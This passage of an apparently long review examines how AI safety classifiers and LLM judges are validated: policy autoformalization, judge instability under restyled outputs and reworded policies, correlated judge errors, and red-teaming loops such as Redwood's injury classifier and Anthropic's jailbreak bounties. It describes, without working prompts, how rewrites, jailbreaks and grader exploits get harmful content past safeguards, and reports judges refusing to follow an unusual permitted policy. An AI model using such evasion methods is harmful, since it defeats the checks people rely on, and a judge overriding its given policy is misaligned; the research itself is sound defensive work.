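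Another check is to translate the formula back into prose, formalize that prose, and use a solver to compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, using a model to translate 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. When the formulas still differed after attempts at repair, a separate language model judged that the reconstructed prose had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original as when they matched. A mismatch can come from any of the three translations, so it doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong. The formulas can also match when both contain the same error. If the first translation drops the exception for faulty kettles, the reconstructed prose will probably lack it too, and so will the second formula. Comparing the original prose with the reconstruction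 might reveal the loss, but that comparison relies on a model's judgement.

Translating a policy several times independently can reveal an ambiguity that a single translation would miss. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, consider the requirement that "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One translation accepts any valid credential, a stricter one requires both sides to present certificates, and a third requires a signed token as well. But choosing a translation by majority vote isn't always safe. In the paper, it gave an unsafe formula for 5 of 20 security properties that experts judged.

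Acar and Goldweber's method instead uses a solver to order the candidate formulas by strictness, and applies the deliberate strictness discussed earlier. It starts from strict candidates that a language model judges sufficient, and moves to a looser one only if the model judges that the additional cases it allows still meet the requirement. The method chose no unsafe formula in the 20 cases. For 152 further statements, the researchers checked only the choices that a model flagged as suspicious and confirmed that 3 were too weak, so there may be more.

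They prove that the method is safe even if every candidate is poor, provided the model never wrongly approves one of these steps. In principle, this protects against all the translations omitting the same exception, since the model should reject every candidate that gets faulty kettles wrong. But the model has to detect the omission, and the translators may have missed the exception for a reason that affects the model too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) found that models did worse at formalizing deliberately incorrect statements, apparently because they tend to write assertions that look valid. Several models might therefore "correct" an unusual policy in the same way.

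Seeded errors test whether a specification is too weak. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) alters examples of correct program outputs and checks whether a specification accepts the originals and rejects the altered ones. One specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists share, required every returned element to be in both lists but didn't require the program to return all the shared elements, so when the right answer was 4 and 5, it also accepted 4 alone. Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". The method also exposed mistakes in the tests themselves, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. Applied to the refund rule, the method would change "no refund" to "refund" for the opened kettle and show that the one-way version accepts both. It could reveal the missing exception only if one of the examples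 involved a faulty item.

Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so tools should make good use of the user's attention. His example is TiCoder, which shows developers inputs on which candidate programs behave differently and asks which behaviour they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave reviewers a readable description of the requests that an access policy allows, and accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%. But people can react only to what the tool shows them, so a shop owner who sees "opened, day 10: no refund" may well approve it without thinking about faulty kettles.

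Cases that people write from experience, such as a complaint about a broken kettle, can introduce a concept that the formal rules lack. AWS produces a more systematic check for omissions, a "fidelity report" that breaks the source document into individual statements and links them to rules, so a reviewer can look for statements that no rule reflects. But if the document never mentioned faulty items, every statement could have a matching rule and the shop would still refuse refunds that it meant to give.

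Missing concepts can also cause errors when the service translates an answer. AWS warns that the service might mark "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. A Valid result covers only the parts of the text that the service translated. The service lists the parts it recognized as relevant but couldn't translate, and companies should check that list before relying on the result.

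### Rules about actions

A rule about actions can avoid the second translation. If a bank forbids its AI agent to make any transfer above $10,000, a program only has to compare that limit with the amount in the agent's request to the payment system. But to apply a rule against messages that help someone launder money, a program first has to interpret each message. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly.

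Someone still has to translate the policy once. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what. A parser checks the rules for errors such as contradictions, and a language model judges whether they keep the meaning of the instructions. An ordinary program then enforces them. If the model approves a rule that changes the meaning, the program will enforce it as written. But people can review a short list of rules before the agent starts work, while they can't review every future message.

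Such rules can leave a lot uncovered. The bank's agent could make ten transfers of $9,000 without breaking the limit. A limit on the daily total would stop that, but the program would need a reliable record of earlier transfers, and someone would have to decide whether a day is the right period. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, takes earlier actions into account, but it guarantees only that the calls comply with those rules, assuming its trusted inputs are correct. Neither the per-transfer limit nor the daily limit would stop a $500 payment to a fraudster unless another rule restricted who could receive money. And if the agent can send email, it could persuade an employee to make a large transfer for it. To prevent that, the bank would have to judge what the email means.

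## How reliable are the judges that supply the correct answers?

A program can check whether a bank transfer exceeds a limit, but most text can't be checked this way, so developers need reference labels to train or score a classifier. Traditionally, people supply these labels. In JailbreakBench, a widely used collection of model responses, three annotators read each response and decide by majority whether it is harmful. But people are slow and expensive, so researchers who need many labels usually get most of them from a judge, a language model that reads a written policy and a case and returns a verdict. Some judges don't read a policy and instead apply one fixed idea of harm that they were trained on. Companies often deploy the same models as guards.

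A judge's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. A classifier trained on many labels can still learn the policy if the judge mislabels one text in twenty at random, because nothing in the texts predicts the errors. But if the judge passes dangerous instructions whenever they are written as a story, the classifier learns to pass them too, and a test that uses the same judge won't detect the mistake.

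### Outputs that look different

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing a response's style can change a judge's verdict. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful. The judge from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used to test models, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% as stories. For the same change, ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses as stories but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's rise amounts to five of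 them, and the sizes of these changes are only rough estimates.

The researchers also altered some responses to mislead the judges while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response under two of the three alterations.

People usually validate a judge on one collection of outputs and then use it on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three ways those other outputs can differ. A new attack method may produce strange text, a new model may write in a different style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognize than others. The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four openly available models. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers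 then tested four judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful.

On average, the judges were right slightly more than half the time, little better than a coin toss. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. When the attacker asked directly, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output from Llama higher than a harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

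These results look worse than they are because of how the researchers chose what to label. To save money, they ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, on all the outputs and had people rate only those it flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag everything in the balanced sample and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on the full set. So "near chance" describes performance only on outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Some of the disagreement may also be over what counts as harmful, since the raters counted useless instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. And because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, the study can't show how many violations StrongREJECT missed.

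The study does give good evidence about false alarms. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) harmful. The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, but this contradicts its own counts. An attack that generates many answers, and counts as successful if a judge flags any of them, will accumulate false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

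### Rewording the policy

In these studies the outputs changed and the standard stayed the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did the opposite. They gave judges the same cases under different versions of a policy, to test three principles:

1. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts.
2. Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts, and from "unsafe" to "safe".
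3. Any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases about which informed people disagree.

The cases were 500 records of AI agents' actions, 300 from a collection called ASSEBench and 200 from another called R-Judge. ASSEBench suits the third principle because each record in its safety portion has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Only about 10% of the records are ambiguous, so the researchers oversampled them to make up half of the 300.

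A language model rewrote a six-point safety policy in five ways. Three were meant to preserve its meaning: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. The other two made small deliberate changes, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid". Three annotators compared each rewrite of the first three kinds with the original on six features: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict, and the implied level of risk. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six features preserved. 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

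This certification is careful, but it is a human judgement about meaning. A lawyer might object to both substitutions in the paper's synonym example, which changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "authorization" to "consent".

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed, which they call jitter. They subtract this from the share of verdicts that change under a rewrite T:

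Δ(T) = P_flip(T) − P_jitter

The result is the excess flip rate. When they moved the exceptions, for example, about 14.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts changed. Its jitter was 5.0%, so the excess was 9.1%. They tested four small, cheap models of the sort that companies use for bulk labelling, and one larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Flips, strict to lenient policy | "Unreasonable" share of flips |
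|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four small judges. Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive to restructured sentences, with an excess of 10.4%, higher than the "up to 9.1%" in the paper's summary. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often under equivalent rewrites than under identical prompts.

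In one case, an agent had republished an article from a public-health website, which human labelers marked safe under both standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed it in all three runs under the original policy, but returned "unsafe" and cited copyright when synonyms were substituted in the policy or its exceptions were moved. In another case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. One judge returned "unsafe" every time under the original policy and "safe" after the exceptions were moved. Weng and colleagues rightly count this flip as a measurement failure, but the second verdict was correct, and a judge that kept its first verdict would have been wrong both times.

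The jitter figures alone give a minimum error rate. If a case has one correct verdict and two identical runs disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs disagreed 6.3% of the time, so at least 3.15% of its runs must have been wrong. The figures don't give a maximum, because a judge with no jitter could still be wrong about every case.

### Two claims about the flips

In Weng and colleagues' results, judges responded on average much more to changes of meaning than to changes of wording. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. Even after subtracting jitter and taking each judge's worst equivalent rewrite, the change of meaning had at least three times the effect of the change of wording, and about twenty times for GPT-5.4-mini. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both kinds of change with "comparable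 strength" and can't tell them apart. However, someone who sees a single changed verdict can't tell which kind of change caused it.

The second claim concerns "unreasonable" flips, which are flips on clear records under equivalent rewrites. They made up 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips, and the paper treats this as a failure that a more capable model still has. But this share includes jitter, the random flips that occur even when the policy is unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench records under five rewrites each, or 750 combinations. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so a flip would count as unreasonable in 300 combinations, or 40%. Flips scattered at random would therefore give a share of about 40%, which is more than the 31% observed, so jitter alone could account for the figure. Of the five judges, only DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher share than random flips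 would produce, and only slightly.

The excess flip rate on clear records alone is better evidence because it allows for jitter. It ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% for the four small judges, and none of these figures is plausibly due to chance. So the wording of the policy affects a few verdicts in every hundred, even on easy cases. The effect is modest, but it could reverse a close comparison between two classifiers.

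### When the policy really changes

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tests whether judges apply the policy they receive or one they absorbed in training. Thirteen models received 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese under several policies. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive category was unsafe, even in a question about where to find help.

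More than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under these variants, but only about 5% did. Removing the policy barely changed accuracy under the standard policy. A test that uses a conventional policy can't distinguish a judge that follows it from one that ignores it, because both give nearly the same answers.

Two further experiments suggest that the judges understood the instructions. When the policy prohibited only mentions of ball sports, most of them classified every prompt correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misclassified 15% to 45% of dangerous prompts that had nothing to do with sport. Refusing to call such prompts "safe" produces wrong labels under that policy, though it may be sensible in an assistant. When the researchers kept the definitions but renamed the classes "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Apparently, the judges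 apply their own definition of "unsafe" when they see the word. Companies with unusual policies may therefore get labels that reflect the conventions of the large AI developers.

This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed up to 71% of their verdicts, but the two studies varied the policy in different ways. In Weng and colleagues' study, judges were told to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, and to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases under the lenient one. A judge can follow those instructions by being stricter or more lenient on every subject, whereas the variants that Alloula and colleagues used require it to change what it counts as unsafe on particular subjects.

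The large response wasn't necessarily correct either. The small judges flipped between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on clear records, which people had labeled the same under both standards. Some of these flips may be right, because ASSEBench's standards aren't identical to the policies in the experiment. But the test for the second principle measures only the direction of the flips, so a judge that answered "unsafe" to everything under the strict policy and "safe" to everything under the lenient one would get a perfect score.

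### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

One remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority, which works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same violation only once in a thousand. If half of each judge's misses instead come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss at least 50 violations in a thousand, and a fourth judge with the same blind spot would miss those 50 too.

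A standard formula expresses this loss. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes varies as much as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to judges choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of about 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, did worse on this measure. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset their correlation was 0.60, so together they were worth 3/2.2, or about 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individually they averaged 71%.

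The high correlation may partly reflect bad reference labels. If a label is wrong and three good judges are right, all three appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affected the result for their ten small judges. That is less reassuring for the strong models on the study's other dataset. They were right 92% of the time, so even a few wrong labels would make up a large share of their apparent errors.

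*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels, each based on the votes of 100 people, but the task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, not safety. Its nine models, from seven families, were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which did test safety judgments, also reports several kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

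Agreement between judges is still some evidence that a label is correct, and disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one judge is wrong. But similar models may make the same mistakes, so a classifier's developer can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The classifier may make those mistakes too, especially if it was trained on the models' labels.

### Better panels, abstention and audits

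A more varied panel helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the panel's effective size on the safety dataset rose from about 2.0 to 3.1 and its accuracy from 67% to 71%. But on the other dataset, the three strongest models did better without the others. Panels may be more useful for reducing errors caused by wording, because the judges Weng and colleagues tested mostly changed their verdicts on different records.

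A judge can also abstain and refer a difficult case to a person. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a version for factual claims, which checks a panel's riskier approvals against evidence. For a safety policy there may be no evidence to look up, so a person has to decide. Developers could run a judge under several equivalent wordings and refer any case on which the verdicts differ. This would catch unstable verdicts but not consistent mistakes, such as when a judge approves harmful stories with full confidence.

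To catch a judge's consistent mistakes, people have to label a sample of texts, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. The sample has to include texts that the judge passed, because those include the violations it missed. Random sampling can turn up very few of these. For example, if a judge passes 9,900 texts and 20 of them are violations, a random sample of 500 will contain about one. Auditors can sample more heavily from unfamiliar styles, languages and attacks, but they then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate an overall rate.

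Human labels aren't a final authority either. In the study by Weng and colleagues, annotators agreed on which records were clear with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.64. Keeping both a strict and a lenient label at least makes such differences visible. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ASSEBench, found that the choice of standard affects which judge looks best. GPT-4.1 did 10.3% better against the lenient labels, and Gemini 2 did 13.2% better against the strict ones.

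Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a judge's verdicts should also publish a "Judge Card". It lists the exact model version, the policy, the settings, the jitter, the results for each principle and the number of answers that the software couldn't read. It also combines the three principles into a single score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

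The list is more useful than the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54, which is rated "fragile". The whole deduction comes from its unreasonable share, which the model's jitter could explain. The card also doesn't report how often the judge is right, so a consistently wrong judge could have an excellent card.

A card applies only to the policy and model version the researchers tested. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four small judges under the first policy, at 1.1%, and the highest under a second, at 6.1%. When the researchers later repeated the original test, Gemini 3 Flash's excess flip rate for restructured sentences had fallen from 10.4% to 2.1%. They suggest that providers may have changed the models. A developer who uses a judge with the same name each month may therefore be scoring classifiers against a standard that has changed.

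## What does testing against adversarial generators show?

Random samples of ordinary text may contain few violations, so developers also search for forbidden texts that the classifier passes. Each one is a counterexample to the claim that the classifier passes nothing the policy forbids. A person or model acting as an adversarial generator proposes texts, and a reference judge labels them. The developers add the forbidden texts that the classifier passed to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

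One confirmed counterexample shows that the classifier is unsound, but a search that finds none shows only that the classifier accepts no forbidden text among those the generator tried. In symbols, A ∩ F ∩ S = ∅, where A is the set of texts the classifier accepts, F is the set of forbidden texts, and S is the set the generator tried. Even if S contains hundreds of thousands of texts, those outside it remain untested. Developers also can't estimate a miss rate from S as if it were a random sample, because the generator chose its texts to get past the classifier.

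A retrained classifier accepts a different set of texts and may pass some that the old version blocked, so a clean result for the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. The same is true of new models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

### Redwood's injury classifier

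The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran an early version of this loop with a deliberately narrow policy. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model read three sentences of a story and write a fourth. The classifier had to block any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. The researchers chose this policy partly because people without special training could recognise a violation. Contractors labelled the texts, and during training an "unsure" label counted as an injury.

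There were three rounds of attack. First, contractors wrote injurious sentences by hand while watching the classifier's score. Then GPT-3 paraphrased the sentences that had got through. In the last round, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers compared the original classifier with the final one:

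| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injuries in ordinary data | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find a counterexample by hand | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes to find one with the tool | 13 | 26 |

The test on ordinary data used about 100,000 story excerpts and found no difference between the original and final classifiers. Both missed 0.08% of injuries. The adversarial test did find a difference, but it also showed that neither classifier was sound. At the rates measured in the adversarial test, a contractor with the tool would find about 37 misses in an eight-hour day against the original classifier and about 18 against the final one.

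Each classifier misses 100% of the adversarial examples written against it, because the tool accepted only texts that the classifier passed, so this miss rate can't be used to compare classifiers. Testing each classifier on examples written against the others is more informative, and the later classifiers missed fewer of these. The earlier classifiers missed the examples written against the final classifier nearly as often as it did, so its remaining failures were probably old weaknesses rather than side effects of retraining.

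The classifier achieved its low miss rate on ordinary data by blocking any sentence that scored above roughly 0.002, a threshold so strict that it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This did little damage because the story model could write another sentence, and raters thought the filtered stories were almost as good as the unfiltered ones. This wouldn't work for a chemist whose question has only one correct answer, because the model couldn't replace that answer if it were blocked.

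The results also depended on who was searching. The contractors' examples against the final classifier tended to be borderline, with injuries implied rather than described. The researchers found more blatant failures, including direct injuries, when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched differently. The doubling in search time therefore applies to those contractors, and a more skilled group might have seen a different change.

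### From a constitution to a classifier

Human labelling limits how often developers can repeat the loop. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* replaces most of that labelling with text that models generate from a constitution, which lists restricted and permitted categories of content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, restricts producing certain listed chemicals but permits explaining how soap is made.

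A model trained to be helpful without regard to harm writes requests in each category and answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known styles of attack. For the first system, a model also invented new attacks, starting from existing forbidden requests.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs and the testers' own reports that the work took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

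To score the testers' answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and used its answers to generate a rubric of key information. A grading model then checked how much of that information appeared in each tester's answer. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grader, producing answers that were much less useful than their high scores implied. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. An attack on a whole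 system can therefore expose a fault in the scoring or the surrounding software, and investigators have to work out which part failed.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a second system with a different constitution that covered chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. However, no human testers had targeted this second system, so the thousands of hours of human attacks and the low refusal rate come from different classifiers.

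An attack success rate also depends on which attacks the researchers include. For the automated test, they kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Only about 16% of the prompts sampled from human testers' attempts succeeded against such a model, apparently because testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. Adding the classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5%, but most of these sampled prompts would have failed without them.

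### The successor and its four test campaigns

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, all of which Anthropic tested with human attackers. The testers now had eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
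|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system needs little compute because its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system refuses 0.050% of all traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so refusals of legitimate requests can't exceed it overall, though they may be much more common among chemists.

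Anthropic's researchers rank the last system as the most robust because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. The last system clearly costs less, but the evidence that it is more robust is weak. If it were as vulnerable as the third system, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the first system's rate, the average would be only 3.7, and testers would find one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two campaigns, replacing four of the questions, raising the top reward and giving testers more help.

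No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third or fourth system. But expert testers outside the programme found some for the third, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's negative result did not show that the system had none. The evidence for the fourth system is a similar negative result from about a third as many queries.

### Classifiers in service in 2026

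Companies now report similar tests of the classifiers on their products. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers detected the tasks and sent them to Opus 4.8. This is evidence that the classifiers recognize cyber work when nobody is trying to hide it. Anthropic tested the safeguards against attackers separately. In September, it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. The company kept a wide safety margin, though the new classifiers block fewer benign requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

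OpenAI has used the counterexample loop too. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity and by covering more of the universal jailbreaks its automated attacks had found. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages measure the models' own refusals, so they aren't evidence about the classifiers.

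Independent testers keep finding failures. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a red team, which simulates attacks, at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI also reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, in its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. These results concern whole systems, not classifiers alone, and depend partly on how much access the testers had.

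The subject of a request can matter more than the attacker's skill. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow class of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment. A classifier that protects well against the biological misuse may offer no protection against the other harms, because its constitution doesn't mention them.

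### When one constitution supplies everything

In Anthropic's automated method, the constitution determines the subject of the training requests, and the generated attacks start from those requests. The test questions cover the same subject, and related Claude models write the answers that the rubrics are based on. If the drafters leave a category out of the constitution, the classifier gets no examples of it, the generator produces no prompts about it, and the grader has no rubric for it.

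Suppose a bank's policy forbids its chatbot to reveal customers' names, addresses and balances, but omits the medical details in their loan files. A generator working from this policy produces thousands of ways to ask for the forbidden details, and the bank retrains its classifier until no attack succeeds. The measured miss rate is now zero, but the chatbot will still reveal that a customer asked for a payment holiday because of cancer. A different generator might elicit this disclosure, but a judge that applies the bank's policy would label it as permitted.

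Training can teach a classifier to allow harmful material that its policy doesn't cover. To keep the chemical-weapons classifier narrow, Anthropic's researchers put harmful requests from other fields, such as creating a computer virus, among the "harmless" training categories. They did this because other safeguards can deal with those requests. Including the harmless categories improved the classifier's robustness by over 40% at a fixed level of strictness. But a classifier that follows its written policy more closely is probably less likely to catch, by chance, a harm that the policy's writers forgot.

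Developers could get some idea of how a classifier treats harms that nobody wrote down by testing it on a restricted category it wasn't trained on. They would delete the category before generating the training data, then measure the classifier's miss rate on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes no such test. Its 5,681 held-out attacks used techniques absent from training, but they concerned the same ten chemical-weapons questions as the other attacks. The researchers also tested the effect of removing categories from the constitution, but they removed only permitted ones.

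A held-out clause is an imperfect substitute for one the drafters forgot. They thought of it, so it may resemble the remaining clauses more than a real omission would. A high miss rate also isn't necessarily a fault, because a narrow classifier is supposed to pass whatever its policy permits. The test is most useful when the developers hope the classifier will generalize beyond the examples in its constitution.

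An independent generator helps find attacks that the developer's own model wouldn't produce. Experts broke Anthropic's third system, and researchers found worse failures than Redwood's contractors had found, which shows the value of a different searcher. Using a model from another company may add less than it seems to, because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Differences in how classifiers work can also reduce shared errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores for attempted jailbreaks than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone. But both had learned from data generated under the same constitution, so this result gives no reason to expect either to catch a category that the constitution omits.

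People can recognize a harm that no document lists, but a testing programme has to give them a reason to look for one. In Anthropic's programmes, the company chose the questions and a model graded the answers, so the human testers replaced the automated generator but not the policy or the grader. They still found problems that automated tests might have missed, and the researchers warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to them. To search for clauses missing from the policy, a programme would have to reward testers for outputs that the policy permits but that its drafters would want to block if they saw them. Someone other than the existing grader would have to judge those reports.

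### Prover-verifier games

A fixed generator eventually becomes a poor opponent, because the classifier learns to block everything it produces. Prover-verifier games train both sides. The prover is a model that writes messages and earns a reward when the verifier accepts them. The verifier is a model that learns to accept only when it should. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which introduced these games, defines a sound verifier v* as follows:

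for every prover p in C_p and every input x, if v*(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1.

Here p(x) is the prover's message about x, a verdict of 1 means "accept", and f(x) is the correct verdict. C_p is the class of provers considered in the game. Completeness, the other desired property, requires that some prover can get the verifier to accept every input it should accept. It is similar to permissiveness in a classifier. In a version for safety, x could be a user's request, the prover would write the reply, and the classifier would be the verifier. The correct verdict would then depend on both the request and the reply.

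The order in which the players choose their strategies matters. If the prover chooses first, the verifier only has to deal with that prover, and the prover may do best by revealing nothing useful. If the verifier chooses first, the prover can look for its weaknesses, so the verifier needs a strategy that works against every prover in the class.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the first player has made the best choice, given how the second will respond. The 2021 paper shows that, in its game, reaching such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound system when the verifier chooses first, but neither necessary nor sufficient when the prover does. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a corresponding theorem for a game with two provers, a helpful one and a "sneaky" one that tries to get incorrect answers accepted.

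These theorems cover only provers in the class C_p. Suppose a policy forbids six texts and the provers in C_p can write only the first four. A verifier that blocks those four and passes the other two makes no errors in the game. No prover in the class can fool it, and changing it can't reduce its errors, so the players are at equilibrium. A stronger prover that can write the fifth text will get it past the verifier. The verifier is still sound over C_p, as the theorem guarantees, but a safety classifier has to be sound over every text an attacker might send.

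Developers can enlarge the class by using a more capable prover or giving it better tools. A verifier that is sound over the larger class is also sound over the smaller one, but the reverse doesn't follow. In practice, it is also hard to know when the game has reached equilibrium. A prover that stops finding successful messages during training may have exhausted the possibilities open to its class, or it may just have stopped improving. Finding out which requires another search, with the same limits as the first.

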